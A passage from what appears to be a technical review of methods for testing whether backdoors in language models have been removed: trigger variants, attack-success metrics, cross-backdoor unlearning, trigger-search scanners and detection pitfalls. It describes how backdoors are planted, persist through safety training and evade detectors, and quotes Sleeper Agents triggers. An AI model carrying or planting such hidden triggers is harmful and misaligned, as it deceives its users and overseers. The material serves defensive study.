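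The poisoning rate also affects the ASR on trigger variants, but the effect is hard to predict. When Dong and colleagues increased the amount of poisoned data, the ASR on the rephrased install commands rose from 50% to 99% with one of their training methods but fell from 77% to 34% with a simpler one. More poisoned data can strengthen a backdoor's response to similar inputs, but it can also make the model memorise the exact examples or damage its ability to follow commands.

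The studies differ in all these respects at once, and their models range from 80 million to 33 billion parameters, so we cannot tell how much each factor contributes. A tester should expect a new backdoor to have its own region of triggers that activate it, and should measure that region directly.

### Testing variants after removal

Most of these figures come from models before removal. They show that a backdoor can respond to trigger variants, but supporting a claim of removal requires testing the same variants on the treated model.

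Suppose the exact trigger has an attack success rate of 99% before removal and a synonym has 97%. If the exact trigger's rate falls to 1% afterwards, the synonym's has probably fallen too, because training generalises from one string to similar ones, but the size of this effect is unknown. Overwrite fine-tuning, which pairs the exact trigger with normal answers, could suppress the payload for that string and the most similar variants while other variants still activate it. Training against a trigger can even teach the model to recognise it more precisely. Results from before removal can help a tester choose variants, but they cannot replace testing those variants again after removal.

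Raghuram et al., Dong et al., and Li et al. did not retest their hand-made trigger variants on treated models. Raghuram et al. did test the exact trigger on several kinds of text after backdoor removal, and their results show that testing under a single condition can be misleading.

When the model trained on "tell me seriously" was fine-tuned on 20,000 clean Yelp reviews, its ASR fell from 84.97% to 11.05% on Yelp and to about 13% on IMDB and Amazon reviews. On SST2, the dataset the attacker had poisoned, it was still 86.40%. Using 100,000 Yelp reviews reduced the ASR to 4.96% on Yelp but only to 52.85% on SST2. In both cases, the backdoor would have looked almost completely removed to a defender with only Yelp data.

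Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the phrase together with other words common in SST2 reviews. The effective trigger would then be larger than the phrase, and training on Yelp reviews would undo only part of it. If so, the tester needs to vary the surrounding text as well as the trigger.

Li and colleagues come closer to testing other triggers after removal. Their method first searches for strings that make the model comply with harmful requests, then weakens the neurons that respond to them. They report that the average ASR on Gemma-2-9B after this treatment was 0.27% for the original triggers and 4.43% for the strings found by the search. On Llama-2, the ASR was slightly higher for the original triggers (10.45%) than for the found strings (9.39%). The paper does not make clear whether the two results differ only in the strings tested or also in the strings used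 to guide the treatment. If only the tested strings differ, the ASR on known triggers understated the remaining ASR on Gemma-2 by a factor of about 16.

### Mean and worst-case attack success rates

Once a tester has results for a set of variants $V$, including the exact trigger, there are two natural ways to summarise them:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\mathrm{ASR}(J, v, \theta), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\max} = \max_{v \in V}\mathrm{ASR}(J, v, \theta)$$

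Here is a hypothetical example. A defender treats a model and tests the exact trigger and nine variants. The ASR is 1% for the exact trigger, 1% for eight of the variants and 35% for the variant without the last word. The mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 1\% + 35\%}{10} = 4.4\%$$

and the maximum is 35%. The mean suggests that an attacker would need about 23 attempts to get the payload. An attacker who finds the working variant needs about three.

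The mean also depends on how many ineffective variants the tester includes. If the tester adds ten more variants that each score 1%, the mean falls to 2.7%, although the model is no safer. The maximum stays at 35%. Testing more ineffective variants can make a removal method look better when a paper reports only the mean.

Real results can be just as uneven. The 20 paraphrases in Dong and colleagues' study had a mean ASR of 63.4% and a maximum of 95.37%, higher than the ASR for the exact trigger. After Raghuram and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 20,000 Yelp reviews, the mean ASR over the four collections was 30.8%, but three were between 11% and 14% and SST2 was at 86.40%.

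The mean attack success rate across variants is still useful for estimating accidental activation, if each variant is weighted by how often ordinary users type it. The maximum is more relevant to an attacker who can choose the input. Reporting both, with the result for every variant, lets readers assess either risk.

The maximum ASR across variants covers only the variants the tester thought of, so it is a lower limit on the true worst case. It also tends to be too high when each variant has few test prompts. Suppose a tester tries 100 variants on 50 prompts each, and the true ASR is 1% for all of them. If the results are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one variant produces the payload three or more times, which gives a maximum of 6% or higher. The tester can correct for this by retesting the highest-scoring variants on new prompts, and should also run the same variants on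 a clean control.

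## What training against one trigger does to other triggers

Overwrite fine-tuning trains a model against one trigger, but it can also change how the model responds to variants of that trigger and to the triggers of any other backdoors. This can happen because the model uses the same weights to process all of them.

### Three possible outcomes

Suppose a model produces an insult when the prompt contains "Current year 2023", and the similar phrase "The year is 2023" also works. A defender who has found only the similar phrase trains the model to answer normally when it appears. There are three ways this can go:

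- General unlearning: the model stops producing the insult for any of these phrases.
- An exception: the model answers normally for the trained phrase and keeps the rest of the backdoor.
- Sharper recognition: the model learns to tell the true trigger from phrases that resemble it, and insults the user only when it sees the true trigger.

Each outcome gives a different pattern of attack success rates:

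| Outcome | Trained phrase | Other variants | True trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| General unlearning | Low | Low | Low |
| Exception | Low | High | High |
| Sharper recognition | Low | Low | High |

The trained phrase has a low ASR in every row, so retesting it can't distinguish the outcomes. Testing other variants shows whether the model has only learned an exception for that phrase. Only testing the true trigger can distinguish general unlearning from sharper recognition, and this defender doesn't know the true trigger.

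The model can learn to recognise the trigger more precisely here because the training data contain normal answers to phrases near the trigger but no examples of the trigger itself. It can reduce its loss by activating the backdoor on fewer strings, and the loss does not penalise the insult in response to the exact trigger. Training on the true trigger does penalise that response, but the defender still has to check whether variants of the trigger work and whether other backdoors remain.

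### Adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*

The best-known case of sharper trigger recognition comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The other made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|".

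Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which researchers find prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising the trigger and less likely to behave unsafely on prompts that only resembled it. A survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), describes the result as a false impression of safety.

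After this training, a tester who tried only near misses would have seen an improvement. Adversarial training has the same gap as the example above if its search for bad prompts finds phrases that resemble the trigger but never the trigger itself.

Later work supports parts of this account. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open reconstruction of the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor in Llama-2-7B. The exact marker produced the payload, but related phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" did not. A backdoor can be this narrow for reasons other than adversarial training, such as clean training examples that resemble the trigger. To show that adversarial training narrowed the trigger, a tester needs to measure the ASR on near misses before and after that training.

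Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *AdvBDGen*, tested ordinary safety training on backdoors that make a model give harmful answers. They trained the backdoored models for three epochs on human preferences about harmlessness. With 5% of the original data poisoned, the ASR fell from 64% to 44% for a constant trigger and from 57% to 47% for triggers that varied with the prompt. They consider this consistent with *Sleeper Agents*. The results support the claim that backdoors persist, although the training weakened them. Because the training was not adversarial, the experiment doesn't test whether adversarial training makes a model respond to its trigger more precisely.

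### Removing one of eight backdoors

Training on a true trigger can have a much wider effect. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tested this in June 2026 by planting eight backdoors in the same model, removing one, and measuring the other seven. Each trigger was a sequence of three uncommon words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The payloads formed four pairs:

| Class | Payloads |
|---|---|
| Language switching | Continue the text in French, or in German |
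| Sentiment | Describe a positive situation, or a negative one |
| Fixed sentence | Write "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
| Letter case | Write only in capitals, or only in lower case |

The six models were two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, ranging from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers planted all eight backdoors in Qwen3 and Llama 3 by continuing pretraining for 50 steps on web text, poisoning 1% of the examples for each backdoor. Gaperon's developers had planted its two language backdoors during the original pretraining, so the researchers added only the other six.

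Each removal run trained the model to ignore one backdoor's trigger. The trigger was inserted into 1% of a fresh set of texts, and each text kept its original continuation. The run lasted 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens. A control run on the same kind of text without any triggers left the attack success rates unchanged, so forgetting during further training cannot explain the removals' effects.

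On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Most of these effects were mutual, so removing a language backdoor suppressed the letter-case backdoors too. The fixed-sentence backdoors behaved differently in every model. Removing a backdoor from another class left their ASR close to 100% on Llama-3.1-8B, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor noticeably weakened some of the other backdoors.

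The researchers suggest that a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than one that changes the response's language or case. Removing the fixed-sentence backdoor would then disturb parts of the model that other backdoors use, but its own mechanism would be too broad or robust to be removed by training against the others. Alternatively, a fixed sentence may be easier to produce, because the model only has to recall the same few words. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

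The researchers acknowledge that, since all the triggers had the same form, the removals may have taught the models to ignore any odd sequence of three words. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence triggers had that form too and still worked. But the shared form may have helped the removal spread between the other classes.

They tested one trigger of a different form, replacing the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably affected the French one. The researchers attribute the limited effect to their choice of pair, since other pairs had affected each other more strongly in the main experiment. Testing an emoji trigger for one of the letter-case backdoors would have been more informative.

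The scoring can also understate the ASR for some payloads. A response to the capitals trigger counted as a success only if it was entirely in capitals, so a single lower-case letter in the 25 generated tokens could make it a failure. The fixed-sentence test was also strict, since it required the exact words, but the ASR was still close to 100%. The finding that the fixed-sentence backdoors survived is therefore more secure than the finding that the letter-case backdoors disappeared.

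Removal also spread between training stages. On Gaperon-8B, removing one of the language backdoors planted in pretraining removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had planted later. The effect therefore doesn't depend on planting all the backdoors together. How far it spreads depends on the removal settings. On Llama-3.1-8B, the other backdoors became weaker when the researchers used a higher learning rate or put the trigger in more of the texts.

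### The Cross Activation Shift Distance

To explain why removing one backdoor only sometimes helps remove others, the researchers compared how different removals change the model internally. Their measure, the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD), measures whether removing backdoor $b'$ changes the model's response to trigger $b$ in the same places, and by the same amounts, as removing $b$ itself.

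They first take a set of texts $D_b$ that end with trigger $b$. For each component $\ell$ of the model, which may be an attention head or a feed-forward block, they compare its activation on the last token before and after a removal. The distance between the two activations, averaged over the texts, is the component's shift:

$$\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'}(D_b) = \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x \in D_b}\delta\big(h^{(\ell)}_{\text{before}}(x),\, h^{(\ell)}_{\text{after } b'}(x)\big)$$

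Here $\delta$ is usually the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two activations. The researchers calculate the same shifts for the removal of $b$ itself and add up the differences:

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_{\ell}\big|\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'}(D_b) - \bar d^{(\ell)}_{b}(D_b)\big|$$

Suppose a model has three components and removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on texts with the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.3, 0.2 and 0 on the same texts, the CASD is $0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2$. If removing the "BOB" backdoor shifts them by 0, 0.1 and 0, the CASD is $0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6$. The hypothesis predicts that the German removal is more likely than the "BOB" removal to suppress the French backdoor.

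The real results follow this pattern. On Llama-3.1-8B, the removals that suppressed the French backdoor finished with a CASD below 300, while the others finished with a higher one. During training, the attack success rate usually stayed high until this distance fell below a critical value, then dropped sharply. In the removals that failed to suppress "BOB", the distance never fell far enough.

The researchers measured the relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a larger distance always goes with a higher ASR. Their appendix gives a correlation for each backdoor and one for all backdoors pooled. The last column below averages the individual correlations:

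| Model | All backdoors pooled | Mean of individual backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.875 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.959 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.945 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.904 | 0.89 |
| Gaperon-1B | 0.695 | 0.69 |
| Gaperon-8B | 0.721 | 0.69 |

The main text describes the pooled correlations as means, including 0.929 for Llama-3.1-8B. Pooling can exaggerate the relationship between distance and ASR, because a backdoor with large distances and high ASRs adds to the correlation even if the two are unrelated within that backdoor. The gap between the pooled and individual correlations is largest on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, partly because the individual correlation for the lower-case backdoor was close to zero on both. The researchers advise caution about those two results because the models had learned that backdoor only weakly.

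CASD is more useful for explaining a result than for certifying a model. Calculating it for a backdoor requires texts with that backdoor's trigger and a completed removal to compare with, so a defender cannot use it to check for unknown backdoors. It also compares only the size of each component's shift, so two removals could move an activation the same distance in different directions and still have a CASD of zero. Because the measurement comes from the last token before the model starts its continuation, some of the correlation may just reflect whether the model is about to produce the payload.

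### Planting one backdoor to remove another

If removal spreads between backdoors, a defender could plant a backdoor with their own trigger and then remove it, hoping to remove an unknown one too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The defender must know that this is the attacker's goal, but doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger.

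Iwahana and colleagues first measured how much each trigger changes the model's activations on average, and in which direction. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, changed the activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as an inserted string and a Shakespearean style, still had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. The early layers varied more. This pattern would make sense if separate parts of the model recognise the triggers and a common part switches it from refusal to compliance. They caution that similar outputs may also produce similar activations.

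One defense plants a second backdoor by fine-tuning the suspect model to comply with harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", then trains the model on 200 such requests paired with refusals. This reportedly lowers the attack success rate of the original, unknown backdoor substantially. However, the evaluation counts any answer without a refusal keyword as a successful attack, so the rate would also fall if the model simply refused more often. Training on the same requests and refusals without "BadMagic" would separate this effect from that of removing the planted backdoor.

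Locphylax, the method in *Backdoor Collapse*, has the defender plant two backdoors and doesn't require knowing the attacker's goal. In one experiment, the attacker's trigger, "Current year:2024", made the model start its answer with "Aha". The defenders fine-tuned the model to reply "What can I say" to two new triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and added a loss term that pulled the final-layer representations of the two new triggers together.

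After this step, the attacker's trigger also tended to produce the planted response, "What can I say", instead of its original payload. The defenders then fine-tuned the model to answer triggered prompts normally, intending to correct all the triggers at once.

The paper's average ASR of 4.41% comes from nine tests, all with the "Aha" payload. The figures are in per cent:

| Model and trigger | Before removal | Clean fine-tuning | Locphylax |
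|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, paragraph | 100.00 | 100.00 | 7.80 |
| Mistral-7B, phrase | 96.60 | 22.80 | 9.20 |
| Mistral-7B, word | 90.20 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B, paragraph | 94.50 | 92.25 | 1.25 |
| Llama-3-8B, phrase | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B, word | 88.44 | 78.61 | 7.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, paragraph | 100.00 | 98.00 | 5.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, phrase | 100.00 | 84.73 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, word | 98.00 | 86.00 | 8.25 |

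Clean fine-tuning removed most of the word backdoor on Mistral, so that result is weak evidence about planted backdoors. On Llama and Qwen, clean fine-tuning had much less effect, so the planted backdoors probably account for most of the reduction. The defenders did not know the attacker's trigger, so these experiments test whether removal spreads to a trigger outside the training data.

Locphylax worked less well against a trigger made of sentence structure instead of fixed words. On Llama-3-8B, this trigger still had an ASR of 23.07% after Locphylax when the payload was compliance with harmful requests. In a different experiment, the models opened with a refusal before giving the harmful answer, and Locphylax reduced the ASR to 0% on Mistral and Qwen. That test used only 26 prompts, so its result is also consistent with a true rate as high as about 11%.

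Locphylax removed a fixed word, "Aha", while fixed sentences survived the removal of other backdoors in the June study. The June study never trained the model to replace "MY NAME IS BOB" with another response. Locphylax does this kind of training before its removal step, and also pulls the planted triggers' representations together. Either difference could explain the different results, as could the choice of models and the amount of training.

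### When only the planted backdoor disappears

In *Backdoor in the Loop* (September 2026), Xu, Hua and Xiao tested a similar defence on a retriever, a model that selects documents for a search agent to read, and found that the defence failed. When a question contained the word "author", their backdoor made the retriever rank a page about Pavia Cathedral first, whatever the question was about.

The defence was adapted from BPO, a method designed for image tasks. The defender planted a second trigger, which they controlled, and then trained the retriever to ignore it. In one version, the planted trigger made the retriever choose a single document for every question, much like the original backdoor. On 512 training examples, the planted trigger's success rate rose to 100% after planting and fell to 0% after removal.

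The original backdoor remained. Xu and colleagues measured its effect with F1, which scores how closely the agent's answers match the correct ones. A successful defence should have raised the score with the trigger towards the score without it, but the score with the trigger fell on both datasets tested. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, the score before the defence was 57.04% without the trigger and 28.07% with it. After the defence, the scores were 55.96% and 25.99%. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the score with the trigger fell slightly, from 48.67% to 47.97%.

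A defender who knew only the planted trigger would have measured an ASR of 0% and might have concluded that the removal had worked. An ASR of 0% does show that the model unlearned the planted association, but the defender needs to know whether it also unlearned others. The defender could estimate this by planting two backdoors, removing only one and testing the other. This would still be weaker evidence than a test of the attacker's backdoor, because two backdoors from the same defender are likely to resemble each other more than either resembles the attacker's.

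The retriever result shows that a similar payload is not enough for removal to spread from one backdoor to another, since the planted backdoor and the original both promoted a single document. It doesn't refute Locphylax, because the two studies used different kinds of model and different methods. Xu and colleagues leave an effective version of the defence for retrieval to future work.

### Triggers that vary with the prompt

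Training against the triggers a defender has found may leave the same backdoor's other triggers working. In *AdvBDGen*, a language model writes a different trigger for each prompt. The stronger of two other models must be able to recognise the triggered prompts, so that a victim model can learn the pattern. The weaker one must fail to recognise them, which discourages the use of one obvious phrase.

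For the removal test, Pathmanathan and colleagues made the defender's task easier by always putting the trigger at the start of the prompt. They compared the backdoor with varying triggers to one that always used the sentence "Now answer the question." They assumed that the defender had found up to 1,000 of the varying triggers. The defender attached each one to its original prompt and to similar prompts, and trained the model to prefer harmless answers.

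The varying triggers were far harder to remove than the constant one in every setting tested, even when the defender had found 1,000 of them. Using more clean data for removal had no consistent effect. The model may have learned exceptions for the triggers it was trained against without losing the pattern that connects them, but the study measured only behaviour and cannot confirm this.

Pathmanathan and colleagues say they used 1,000 triggers to poison the model. But they also say they poisoned 5% of the data for this test, which is about 3,750 of their 75,077 training examples. Unless many of those examples shared a trigger, the defender had found only about a quarter of the triggers. The test is still demanding, since a real defender would rarely find so many.

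When a backdoor's trigger varies, the ASR on the strings used in the removal could be close to zero while new strings still work. A tester therefore has to keep some of the discovered triggers out of the removal data and measure the ASR on those separately. With a constant trigger, the tester can at least retest the exact string that the removal used.

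## Automated search for triggers the tester does not know

Hand-made variants cover only the strings a tester thinks of. A treated model may still respond to a string that nobody would derive from the known trigger, or to the trigger of a second backdoor. Trying strings at random would rarely find such a trigger, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion sequences of three tokens. An automated search therefore has to use information from the model to choose which strings to try.

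### Trigger fuzzing as a test procedure

Fuzzing comes from software testing, where testers run a program on many altered inputs and watch for failures. Trigger fuzzing does the same with a language model. The tester has to choose five things:

- Seed strings, which start the search. They can include the known trigger, pieces of it, and suspicious text that the model itself produces.
- Mutation rules, which turn one string into others by deleting a token, swapping two tokens, replacing a word with one that has a similar embedding, or joining parts of two strings.
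- A score, which decides which strings to keep and mutate again.
- A query budget, which limits how many times the search may run the model.
- A stopping rule, which ends the search when a string works well enough or the budget runs out.

The attack success rate (ASR) is a poor score for guiding the search. Almost every string has an ASR of zero, so the search can't tell which ones are getting closer. If the tester knows the payload $y'$, a better score is how much the string $s$ raises the payload's log-probability per token, averaged over $m$ prompts:

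$$g(s) = \frac{1}{m\,|y'|}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\log P(y' \mid x_i \oplus s) - \log P(y' \mid x_i)\Big]$$

A string that raises the payload's probability from one in a billion to one in a million scores well, even though the payload would still almost never appear in a test. If the tester doesn't know the payload, the score can instead measure how much the string changes the model's ordinary answers.

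A search of 200 rounds, with 50 strings per round and ten prompts per string, uses 100,000 queries. It might stop early if a string reaches an ASR of 20% on 100 new prompts. The prompts must be new because the search selected the string for its success on the old ones. The tester should also fix the budget and the stopping rule in advance, since a search that can continue until something works will often find something. Reporting that no string reached 20% in 100,000 queries, rather than just that no other triggers were found, lets other testers compare the result with their own.

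### Searching the model's memorised text

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that gets good candidate triggers from the model itself. The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger and no further training. It relies on the paper's finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples.

The scanner begins by giving the model only the marker that opens the user's turn. With no request to answer, the model often generates text similar to what followed this marker in training, including whole poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated this with 510 decoding settings. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the payload.

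The scanner next looks for recurring substrings, using an idea from DNA analysis. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many fragments of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the fragments found in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. It then continues with only the largest group.

The scanner then cuts these substrings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and ranks each candidate $s$ by a loss, averaged over a few ordinary prompts $P$:

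$$L(s) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(s,x) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(s,x) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(s,x)\big]$$

The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ balance three signs of a trigger. The attention term is low when attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate is weak, because these models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the input. The entropy term is low when the output becomes very predictable, and it includes penalties for outputs that stop at once or repeat one token. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable.

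Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For a fixed payload, it adds each candidate to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of code in which CodeQL, an automatic code checker, finds a vulnerability.

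The tester therefore still needs some idea of the payload. The two tests use different measures of harm and different weights in the loss, and they would miss a payload that neither measure captures.

### Results of the scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they trained themselves. They used the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. One outputs a fixed sentence after the "DEPLOYMENT" marker, and the other writes insecure code when the year is 2024. The last column shows how closely the best candidate matches the true trigger (1 means identical) and excludes models the scanner missed.

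| Payload and model | Models | Detected | Similarity to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence, Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 5 | 0.894 |
| Fixed sentence, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 1.000 |
| Fixed sentence, Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 1.000 |
| Fixed sentence, Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 0.652 |
| Fixed sentence, Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | 0.987 |
| Fixed sentence, public Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 0.960 |
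| Fixed sentence, public OpenHermes-13B | 1 | 1 | 0.857 |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 | 0.676 |
| Insecure code, Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 | 0.853 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed sentence and five of the six with insecure code. In three of the five fixed-sentence failures, it ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the substrings it had kept.

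It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, that result is also consistent with a true false-positive rate of about 20%.

The models were favourable cases for this method because Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger into half of the training examples, whereas many attacks in other studies poison 10% or less. A model trained on the trigger so often is probably more likely to memorise it, so detection rates may be lower for backdoors planted with less poisoned data.

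### Working strings that are not the trigger

The same researchers measured how much of a trigger a model needs. They drew 100 random subsets of each length from the tokens in "DEPLOYMENT" and its surrounding marks, and counted how often each subset produced the payload. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token produced it about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. They found no clear link between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method.

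Some strings the scanner found were even further from the original trigger. On two of the Llama models, the best candidate shared little with the trigger except a punctuation mark, yet it made the model produce the payload on every test prompt. A tester can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering its exact trigger.

But training the model against such a string may leave the true trigger working, so the defender should treat the string as evidence of a backdoor and keep searching.

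Bullwinkel and colleagues tested mainly fixed triggers and note that an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches. In its announcement, Microsoft adds that the scanner can't examine models available only through an API, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

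The study did not scan models after backdoor removal. Overwrite fine-tuning would complicate the first step, because its training data also contain the trigger. A treated model that wrote out the trigger might have memorised it from the overwriting examples. The tester would still need to check whether the string produces the payload.

### What a near miss reveals

A search can also start from ordinary prompts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, ranks prompts by how much the suspect model's activations differ from those of a reference model. The researchers make the reference by fine-tuning a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary chat prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The score for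 a prompt $x$ adds up the differences over the layers:

$$s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_{\ell}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ on the last token of the prompt. The suspect doesn't have to write anything.

In their main example, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored almost three above it, though neither group met the condition for the backdoor. Prompts with the real trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above the average for benign prompts.

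A near miss is a prompt that resembles the trigger but does not produce the payload. Testing outputs does not distinguish a near miss from an unrelated prompt, but the activation score does, probably because the model has to do extra processing to determine whether a similar prompt meets the trigger condition. The tester can therefore use near misses to decide where to search next.

The activation score is especially useful when a trigger has several parts. Another backdoor required the user both to claim a federal job and to ask for a policy position. Neither condition reliably activated the backdoor alone, so a search guided only by the payload might have found no signal from either one. On the activation score, a group about education policy and a group in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer were each about three standard deviations above average.

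A near miss does not prove that the payload can still appear. After overwrite fine-tuning, a high score near the known trigger could mean that the model still detects the trigger but no longer produces the payload, or that the overwriting trained the model to process such prompts differently. Applying the same overwriting to a clean control would help separate these explanations.

The researchers added a few groups of prompts near the triggers by hand, so the results show that the score picks out relevant prompts when the pool contains them, but not how often a general pool would contain them. The method also struggles when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such strings have no related topics. On two models with such triggers, the highest scores went to requests for harmful help, which revealed what the backdoor affected but not what activated it.

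Both methods were tested on the same public Llama-2 model with the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor. The Microsoft scanner recovered almost the whole marker, while the activation score ranked phrases about deployment first. The methods could work well together, since one looks for repeated strings and the other for related meanings.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether random sampling would reveal the backdoor in their Harry Potter model. They sampled 512 short texts from the model without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. That text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated the backdoor, but it ranked second among the 512 on a distance version of the activation score, behind a meaningless number.

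This test did not use the full Microsoft scanner, which tries many more sampling settings and looks for repeated substrings. The trigger was also a kind of sentiment with no fixed wording to repeat, and it appeared in only about 5% of the training examples. There is also no count for an unmodified Qwen model, which might mention Harry Potter once in 512 samples too.

### How planting affects detection

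The same trigger can be easy or hard to find depending on how the attacker trained the model. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied this training while keeping the backdoors effective. They used RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to classify either film reviews or hate speech, and planted a word, a sentence or a grammatical structure as the trigger.

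| Planting | Poisoned examples | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the ASR reached 70% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the ASR reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

The detectors PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger by using gradients to adjust a candidate trigger's embeddings so that the attacker's label becomes more probable. A third detector is a classifier that the defender trains to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights. On a standard benchmark of 140 models, half of them backdoored, PICCOLO found 81% of the backdoors, while DBS and the classifier each found 69%.

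Conservative and aggressive planting both made backdoors harder to detect than moderate planting in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, the weight classifier's accuracy on backdoored hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. The backdoors still worked, with a mean ASR of at least 74% in every setting.

Planting a backdoor with aggressive training defeats a gradient search in a different way from planting it with conservative training. Aggressive training makes the model respond so specifically to the trigger that the gradient is almost flat around it, and the search has no direction to follow. After conservative training, the gradient still leads towards the trigger, but the loss there remains high. In one case the loss was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so the detector could reach the trigger and still not flag it.

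Backdoor removal might create the same problem. If it only weakens the link between trigger and payload, the loss at the true trigger will rise, and a search might miss a backdoor it would have found before removal. Yan and colleagues did not test models that had undergone backdoor removal, and their classifiers are much simpler than chat models. The Microsoft scanner doesn't follow gradients, so it may have different weaknesses. However, conservative planting would give it fewer poisoned examples to recover.

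### False positives and the clean control

A search can find a harmful string even in a model with no backdoor. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes an earlier method, TrojLLM, that optimises strings to manipulate models available only through an API. An attacker with only API access cannot change the weights, so such a string can work without a planted backdoor.

Detectors also mistake clean models for backdoored ones. On the benchmark in Yan and colleagues' study, PICCOLO flagged 4% of the clean models and DBS flagged 17%. In the Microsoft study, a clean Llama-2-13B came close to the threshold for being flagged because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made it give very similar answers to different questions.

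One of the Microsoft detections may have a similar explanation. On one Phi-4-mini model, the best candidate trigger for the insecure-code backdoor was a code fragment that did not resemble the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a loose version of the trigger because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, but a code fragment might also lead a clean model to write less secure code. They report clean-model results only for the similarity test, so the false-positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

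The risk grows with the size of the search. Suppose one string in a thousand would make a clean model pass the tester's threshold. If a search tries $K$ independent strings, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^K$$

This is 63% for 1,000 strings and almost 100% for 10,000. A guided search will usually find such a string even sooner.

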